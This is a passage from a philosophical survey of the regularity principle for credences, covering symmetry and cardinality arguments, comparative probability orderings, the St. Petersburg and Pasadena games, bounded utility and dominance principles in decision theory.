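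Parker's *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (2012) shows that, under regularity, some set of points on a line differs in probability from a shifted copy that does not overlap it. Neither set contains the other, so we cannot explain the difference by saying that a set naturally becomes less probable when it loses a point.

Parker admits that no uncontroversial physical process is perfectly symmetrical in this way. But if regularity is a norm for credences, the argument requires only that an agent may reasonably treat all directions alike. Parker also criticises an argument on the same side that Benci and colleagues constructed to refute. If someone removes a ticket from a fair infinite lottery, the urn looks the same as before, yet each remaining ticket should supposedly have a better chance. Parker replies that removing a ticket is different from learning that it has lost, so the usual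 calculation for a losing ticket does not automatically apply to a removed one.

*Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (2025) rejects the principle that any two regions of a sphere that differ by a rotation are equally probable, and ends by questioning such principles for non-measurable regions, which are too irregular to have a well-defined area. These objections to symmetry principles do little to help regularity, since Parker's sets are countable and measurable. The coin and circle arguments therefore seem to me to show that regularity has a real drawback, though not a contradiction, because it requires some events that look perfectly alike to differ in probability.

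### Larger sample spaces

Hájek also brings back credence 0 by enlarging the target. Suppose the dart lands at random on the *hyperreal* interval from 0 to 1. For every infinitesimal ε, each point lies inside an interval of width ε, whose probability is ε. The point's probability must then be smaller than every positive hyperreal, so it is 0. In what Hájek calls an arms race, a defender of regularity can add still smaller infinitesimals, but the opponent can then enlarge the target again.

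Alexander Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, proved that the opponent can always win if the defender has to choose the values first. He assumes the Axiom of Choice, which lets the members of any set be lined up in a queue where every group of members has a first. As Hájek states the result, regularity fails whenever the sample space has more members than there are available values. For a short proof, put the outcomes in such a queue and consider, for each one, the event that the actual outcome is somewhere ahead of it. Each event contains all the earlier ones and at least one more outcome, so by additivity a regular agent must have a higher credence in it than in any earlier one. The agent therefore needs at least as many values as there are outcomes.

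The proof assumes that the agent has a credence in each of these events, that credences are finitely additive, and that adding a positive value to any value increases it. It assumes no symmetry. It does not replace the countability proof, because the interval from 0 to 1 has no more points than there are real numbers.

Hofweber responds by choosing the range of probability values after the sample space, so that there are always enough of them. Benci and colleagues do this in their theory, where each ticket in a fair lottery over the natural numbers, for example, has probability 1/α, and α is an infinite number that measures how many tickets there are. Hájek objects that this departs from Kolmogorov's approach, which fixes the range of values in advance, and asks what the additivity axiom would then look like. He adds that an agent's possibilities may be too numerous to form a set.

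Choosing the range of credence values to fit the sample space seems a reasonable answer to Pruss's theorem. Regularity requires each agent to give positive credence to that agent's possibilities, but it does not require every agent to use the same number system. This choice does not answer Williamson's argument, however, because 0 is the only solution to x = x/2 no matter how many infinitesimals are available.

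### Likelier than the impossible, but still at credence 0

An agent can have credence 0 in both the dart's landing on ½ and a contradiction, and still consider the landing more likely. Thong attributes this position, which lies between regularity and treating the two alike, to de Finetti, Easwaran and Hájek's 2012 paper. Easwaran calls it a "numerical fallacy" to assume that the numbers alone must show which of two events is more likely. An agent's state of mind also includes a set of possibilities and a set of conditional credences. The landing on ½, unlike a contradiction, is true in one of the possibilities. This gives Tang the distinction he wanted between certainty and credence 1, because an agent is certain only of what is true in every possibility.

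Thong considers three rules for ranking events by these means. Each says that A is less likely than B *if and only if* a certain condition holds:

- **Containment:** A has a lower credence than B, or B contains everything in A and more.
- **Conditional credence:** A has a lower credence than B, given that A or B is true.
- **Difference:** the part of A outside B has a lower credence than the part of B outside A, given that exactly one of A and B is true.

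All three rank landing on ½ above a contradiction. Thong's counterexample concerns two larger events. In it, the dart is equally likely to land in any two closed intervals (intervals that include both endpoints) of the same length.

1. [0.1, 0.2] and [0.8, 0.9] are equally likely, because both have length 0.1.
2. Remove the endpoint 0.2 from the first interval, which leaves [0.1, 0.2). If every possible event is likelier than an impossible one, this makes the interval less likely than before.
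3. So [0.1, 0.2) is less likely than [0.8, 0.9].

None of the rules gives this result. Both events have credence 0.1, neither contains the other, and given that one of them occurs, each has credence 0.5. Since the events do not overlap, the third rule makes the same comparison as the second.

The easiest fix is to replace "if and only if" with "if". The rules then still rank every possible event above the impossible one, but they don't settle some other comparisons. Thong thinks the counterexample also defeats Easwaran's reply to the argument that a likelier event must have a higher credence. This conclusion seems too strong, because the weakened rules still provide a case where one event is likelier than another and both have credence 0. Easwaran does lose a complete account of such comparisons. Pruss's impossibility result already counts against finding one, and Thong (2025) adds that four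 claims about regularity and confidence orderings are jointly inconsistent. One of the four is that two particular ways of ordering the events in a lottery over the natural numbers are each rational for some agent.

DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, constructs an ordering that handles Thong's intervals. It compares events by total length and breaks ties by counting individual points. The ordering covers only events built from finitely many intervals and points, so it includes nothing like the infinite set of marks on Parker's circle.

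DiBella's main result is that such orderings violate monotone continuity, the counterpart of countable additivity for orderings. Many philosophers accept the uniform dart throw but reject a fair lottery over the natural numbers, because only the lottery violates countable additivity. Under monotone continuity, if B is at least as likely as every event in a growing sequence, B is at least as likely as the event that they jointly make up. In the lottery, take the events "one of the first i tickets wins", for each i = 1, 2, 3, …, and let B be "some ticket other than ticket 1 wins". B is at least as likely as each event in the sequence, because tickets 2 to i + 1 are as likely to include the winner as tickets 1 to i. Together, the events in the sequence make up "some ticket wins". But B leaves out ticket 1, so if a win for ticket 1 is likelier than an impossibility, B is less likely than "some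 ticket wins", which violates monotone continuity.

The dart throw fails in the same way. Let the growing sequence be [0, ½), [0, ¾), [0, ⅞), …, and let B contain every point strictly between 0 and 1. B is at least as likely as each interval in the sequence, since swapping the point 0 for the interval's missing endpoint gives a set inside B. But the intervals together make up [0, 1), which contains all of B and also 0. DiBella therefore argues that anyone who rejects the fair lottery for violating countable additivity should also reject the uniform dart throw. DiBella does not say whether to reject both or accept both.

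The result depends on a weak comparative form of regularity, according to which an agent is never required to be at least as confident in something impossible as in something possible. DiBella defends it by counting a proposition as possible for an agent unless the agent should be certain that it is false. Suppose an agent should be at least as confident in an impossible B as in a possible A. By additivity, the agent should then be at least as confident in "not A" as in "not B". Since B is impossible, the agent should be certain of "not B", and therefore of "not A". But then A is not possible, contrary to the supposition.

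Williamson's coin argument, if sound, also refutes the comparative principle. DiBella replies that the argument assumes that an event's intrinsic features alone settle how confident one should be in it, when its relations to other events may also matter. Even if DiBella is right, an agent can satisfy the principle and still have credence 0 that the dart will land on ½.

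## The conflict with expected utility theory

The dart and the coins threaten regularity because they have too many outcomes. Prizes that grow without limit cause a different problem by affecting what a regular agent can decide. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, Hájek says that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action, but he does not list the premises there. He gives an argument for that conclusion in other work, chiefly his essay *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* and, with Michael Smithson, *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities* (2012).

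### The St. Petersburg and Pasadena games

According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose an option whose expected utility is at least as high as any other's. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004), alternates rewards with penalties. Assume for now that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

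| First heads on toss | Probability | St. Petersburg payoff | Adds to expectation | Pasadena payoff | Adds to expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 | $2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 1 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 1 | $2.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 1 | −$4 | −1/4 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | $2ⁿ | 1 | ±$2ⁿ/n | ±1/n |

Each row of the St. Petersburg game's payoff table adds 1 to the game's expected utility, so the total is infinite. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hájek reached the same value without an infinite sum. A version of the game limited to ten tosses is worth 10, and one limited to eleven is worth 11. The full game is never worse than any of these shorter games and is sometimes better, so it must be worth more than every finite number.

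The Pasadena payoffs, added in the order of the table, give 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which is about 0.69. But suppose we add the same terms in another order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

If we subtract from each gain the loss that follows it, we get 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the first series, or about 0.35. Other orders can give any total we like. To reach 100, we add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, and keep alternating in this way. We never run out of either, because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity on their own. The total settles on 100 because the terms keep shrinking toward zero.

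Expected utility is a weighted sum over possible outcomes. Its definition does not specify an order for the terms, so it gives no reason to add them in the order in which the tosses happen. Nover and Hájek conclude that the Pasadena game has no expected utility.

### How a remote chance affects every choice

Nobody is likely to be offered either game. Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* set out an influential version of expected utility theory, remarked that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game "is a liar", because no bank has that much money. Hájek answers that decisions depend on the agent's credences, even if no bank could pay. Suppose an agent has credence one in a trillion that the offer is genuine. Each row of the table then adds a trillionth instead of 1, but there are infinitely many rows, so the expected utility is still infinite. Multiplying the other game's undefined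 expected utility by a trillionth likewise leaves it undefined.

The agent does not even need an offer. Hájek's example is a choice between Chinese food and pizza for dinner. Either evening could conceivably end with a Pasadena game. For a regular agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent gives positive credence to every possibility.
2. Whatever the agent does, a genuine Pasadena game might follow.
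3. Rational credences follow known chances. So, given that the game is genuine, the agent's credence that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ.
4. An act that has a positive credence of leading to the Pasadena game has no expected utility.
5. So none of the agent's acts has an expected utility, and the theory does not rank any of them above another.
6. A rational agent can rank some acts, such as a good dinner above a bad one.
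7. So expected utility theory cannot be the right account of rational action for a regular agent.

If the St. Petersburg game replaces the Pasadena game, every act has infinite expected utility, so all acts tie. But a regular agent is worse off, because a St. Petersburg game with losses in place of gains is also possible, and the two together make the expected utility ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

Regularity matters in step 2. People who use far-fetched games to criticise decision theory usually have to explain why such games matter, but a defender of logical or metaphysical regularity has already agreed that a bare possibility deserves positive credence. Doxastic regularity is less vulnerable to the argument, because an agent who is certain that no such game will occur need not give it any credence. The argument therefore fits the two versions that Hájek's 2012 paper considers.

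The argument also needs Step 6, which says that rational agents can sometimes choose on the basis of expected utility. Without it, the game yields absurd advice but no formal contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* observes of the original puzzle. Even with Step 6, the argument does not settle which of the conflicting norms is at fault. Hájek told 80,000 Hours that an agent must be either "practically irrational or theoretically irrational". Giving the game positive credence ruins the agent's decisions, but giving it credence 0 goes beyond the evidence. Hájek and Smithson take it as a premise that epistemic rationality requires open-mindedness about contingent matters that the evidence has not settled. Using the conflict to argue against regularity means keeping the theory of action and giving up that kind of open-mindedness.

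### Ruling the games out

The simplest reply is to give such games credence 0, which means giving up regularity. Hájek argues that this would also have been uncomfortable for Jeffrey, who thought that nothing outside logic and mathematics had to be certain. It would become certain that there are no St. Petersburg games, and also that there are no Moscow games, which pay a dollar more than the St. Petersburg game in every case. No axiom of probability requires these certainties. Some statisticians prefer to leave the games out of their models altogether, but an agent who assigns a possibility no credence at all, not even 0, also violates regularity.

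Another reply changes the utilities. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that the utility of money grows with its logarithm. Using logarithms to base 2, the utility of $2ⁿ is n, and the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which equals 2, the utility of $4. The game is then worth only as much as a certain $4. But Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the payoffs are $4, $16, $256, …, their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, …, and the expected utility is again infinite.

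Only a limit on utility blocks every such game. If every utility lies between −B and B, so does every expected utility, and the order of addition no longer matters. A regular agent with bounded utilities can therefore compare any two dinners, though the comparison may still be strange. If B is a trillion, a credence of one in a billion in an outcome with utility near B adds about 1,000 units to a dinner's expected utility, which may be far more than the difference between the meals. Hájek and Jackson make a similar point in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* about Pascal's Wager, the argument that the infinite reward of salvation makes belief in God the best bet. A large enough finite reward would also make belief the best bet for every actual person who gives God's existence positive credence.

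Hájek thinks a limit on utility is hard to justify. We can explain why probability cannot exceed 1 and an angle cannot exceed a full turn, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a limit on utility. One of his students once joked that his own utility was his distance from his hometown, which has no upper limit. A limit seems even less plausible when utility measures the total good of a population, since each additional happy life should presumably count as much as the previous one.

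His more technical objection concerns Jeffrey's representation theorem, which recovers an agent's probabilities and utilities from their preferences. The preferences determine a unique probability function only if the utilities are unbounded above and below. Otherwise, infinitely many probability functions fit the preferences equally well. So if rationality required bounded utilities, we could never use the theorem to attribute precise credences to a rational agent.

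This objection is weaker than the first. It depends on Jeffrey's framework, whereas Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility determine a single probability function even though they imply that utilities are bounded. Hájek himself says that Jeffrey took probabilities to be more basic than preferences. On that view, an agent could have precise credences that their preferences do not reveal. Bounded utility remains the best way to keep both regularity and expected utility theory, but its defender has to claim that rationality requires utilities to be bounded, not just that human utilities are bounded.

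The standard axioms of preference offer a different reason to exclude infinite values. One of them, continuity, requires that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between C and A is exactly as good as B. Suppose C is the St. Petersburg game, B is $1 and A is nothing. If the game has infinite utility, a gamble with any positive probability of playing it is better than $1, and a gamble with probability 0 is worse. No gamble between the game and nothing is exactly as good as $1, so the agent violates continuity.

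Hájek sees some merit in the axiom. An agent who violates it in this way would pay a million dollars for the game and would just as readily pay the same for a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it. The house can make the agent's loss as probable as it likes, and the agent will still pay. Hájek suggests calling this a "1 − ε Dutch Book", where ε is the tiny probability that the agent gets to play.

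Jeffrey's axioms imply that a prospect with positive probability never has infinite utility. So if the utilities of the payoffs grow as in the St. Petersburg game, the agent must have credence 0 in the game. This makes the permissible credences about a coin depend on the prizes, which seems odd. An agent who satisfies regularity can't avoid the difficulty just by doubting that the bank will pay. Such doubts can make the credence that the first heads comes on toss 100 *and* the bank hands over $2¹⁰⁰ much smaller than 1/2¹⁰⁰, but regularity also requires positive credence that the bank always pays.

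The axioms are also not enough to guide a choice between the games. Hájek and Nover's *Complex Expectations* discusses a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the St. Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. An agent could therefore obey the axioms and prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays a dollar more in every case.

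### Indeterminate credences and comparisons

Hájek and Smithson propose that the agent have an indeterminate credence in the Pasadena game. We can represent the agent by a set of probability functions, some of which give the game probability 0 while others give it positive probabilities up to, say, one in a trillion. The agent is open-minded because the highest probability is positive, and Hájek and Smithson think that a lowest probability of 0 is enough to guide action. Presumably pizza ranks above Chinese food as usual under the functions that give the game probability 0, and the other functions don't reverse this ranking.

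This proposal also suggests a way to avoid semi-Dutch books. Suppose the agent's credence in A ranges from 0 to 0.01. Giving away a $1 bet on A has an expected gain of 0 under one probability function and a negative expected gain under the rest, so the agent has a reason to refuse. But the proposal gives up regularity as Shimony and Carnap understood it, since some of the functions assign probability 0 to a possibility. Those functions also determine every ordinary decision, so at dinner the open-minded agent acts exactly like someone who has ruled the game out.

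Other replies compare options without first giving each a value. Hájek, in work planned with Michael Quinn, suggests calculating the expected *difference* between two options. The Moscow game pays a dollar more than the St. Petersburg game whatever happens, so the expected difference is $1 even though both games have infinite expectations. Likewise, if pizza is two units better than Chinese food and the same Pasadena game would follow either meal, the game's payoffs cancel out and the expected difference is two units in favor of pizza.

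This method works less well for a regular agent. A game might follow the pizza but not the Chinese food, or vice versa, and the agent must give both possibilities positive credence. In either case, the game's payoffs have nothing to cancel against, so the expected difference is undefined too. Hájek admits the method will not solve every problem with infinite utilities.

*Making Do Without Expectations* develops a related theory of relative utilities. It also shows that an earlier proposal by Easwaran is limited. He valued the Pasadena game at the number that its average payoff very probably approaches over many plays, but some similar games have no such number.

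A regular agent could instead break ties between infinite expectations by choosing the act most likely to lead to an infinite payoff. Hájek and Jackson attribute this rule to Schlesinger, who used it to defend Pascal's Wager. The rule ranks acts, but an agent who always gives infinite payoffs some credence would apply it constantly. When choosing between two dinners, the agent would consider the quality of the food only if both offered exactly the same chance of an infinite payoff.

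### A free chance at a million dollars

Giving up regularity creates its own problem for expected utility theory. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek imagines a free ticket that pays a million dollars if a random dart lands on ½ and nothing otherwise. For an agent with credence 0 in that landing, the ticket's expected utility is

0 × 1,000,000 + 1 × 0 = 0.

Refusing the ticket also has expected utility 0, so the theory treats the two options as equally good. But taking the ticket weakly dominates refusing it, because it costs nothing and might make the agent rich. Hájek says taking it is better, and considers the case a counterexample to expected utility theory as philosophers usually interpret it.

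Regularity would give the right answer here, because an infinitesimal credence in the outcome ½ makes the ticket worth slightly more than nothing. The case reverses Shimony's, since the agent is offered a free bet instead of giving one away.

An obvious repair is to use weak dominance as a tie-breaker between options with equal expected utility. The agent then takes the free ticket without changing any credences.

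The rule leaves many ties unbroken, though. A ticket that pays $1 if the dart lands on ½ and a ticket that pays a million dollars if it lands on ⅓ both have expected utility 0, and neither dominates the other. The agent cannot be indifferent between them. A ticket that pays $2 on ½ dominates the $1 ticket but not the million-dollar ticket. If the agent were indifferent between the million-dollar ticket and each of the others, consistency would require indifference between the $1 and $2 tickets, but the rule requires the agent to prefer the $2 ticket. So an agent who uses only this tie-breaker has incomplete preferences.

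Primitive conditional credences can help distinguish the two tickets. Given that the dart lands on ½ or ⅓, an agent who treats the points alike has credence ½ in each. On that condition, the million-dollar ticket is worth $500,000 and the $1 ticket is worth 50 cents. This approach fits Hájek's general recommendation to replace the ratio formula, although he says of expected utility theory only that it also seems to need revision.

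Hájek's second example shows that dominance has to be more than a tie-breaker. In the standard theory, the probability that the dart lands in a non-measurable set of points is undefined. Suppose a free ticket pays a million dollars if the dart lands in one such set. The ticket's expected utility is also undefined, so taking it cannot tie with refusing it, but Hájek still thinks the agent should take it.

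### Dominance against symmetry

Weak dominance also conflicts with the idea that equivalent bets have equal value. Pruss's *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* restates a result from his 2013 paper on null probability and rotation. The result uses an infinite series of marks like those on Parker's circle, with a fair spinner in place of the dart. One bet pays a dollar if the spinner stops on any mark except the first, and another pays a dollar if it stops on any mark. The second bet weakly dominates the first, but the two differ only by a rotation. An agent who treats all directions alike should therefore be indifferent between them, but an agent who follows weak dominance must prefer the second.

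Both bets have expected utility 0 for an agent with real-valued credences, so the tie-breaker applies and produces this preference. Pruss is not very impressed by the example, because an agent could reasonably ignore outcomes with zero or infinitesimal probability. But an agent who ignores them has no reason to take the free ticket on ½.

Pruss's newer result shows that strict dominance has the same problem. Choose an irrational number x, and put two points on the circle in the same family if some whole number of turns through x degrees takes one to the other. Use the Axiom of Choice to pick a starting point in each family. Every point is then n turns from its starting point, where n is a positive or negative whole number or zero. Let a bet pay n/(1 + |n|) dollars, which is always between −1 and 1. If we add one more turn of x degrees to each spin before working out the payoff, n goes up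 by 1, so the bet pays more *wherever* the spinner stops. An agent who treats all directions alike should not care about the extra turn, but strict dominance requires the agent to prefer it.

The proof makes no assumptions about probabilities, so accepting regularity does not avoid its conclusion. The proof also implies that a conflict with symmetry is not by itself a good reason to reject weak dominance, since few people would reject strict dominance for the same reason. Pruss suggests limiting dominance principles to bets that someone could physically carry out. This would exclude his own example, because nobody could check which starting point belongs to a given result. It might also exclude Hájek's ticket, since no instrument could confirm that a dart had landed on exactly ½.

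Pruss draws a further consequence for anyone who rejects regularity because of Williamson's coins. He considers a row of fair coins that is infinite in both directions, and shows that there is a bet on the row that pays more on every non-repeating sequence if the sequence is shifted by one place. The shift doesn't change the payoff on repeating sequences, which have total probability 0. So the shifted bet is never worse and is better with probability 1. But Williamson's argument assumes that shifting a series of tosses by one place doesn't change its probability, and by the same reasoning the shift shouldn't change the value of a bet. An agent who accepts that assumption must therefore be indifferent between the two bets, even though the shifted one is better with probability 1.
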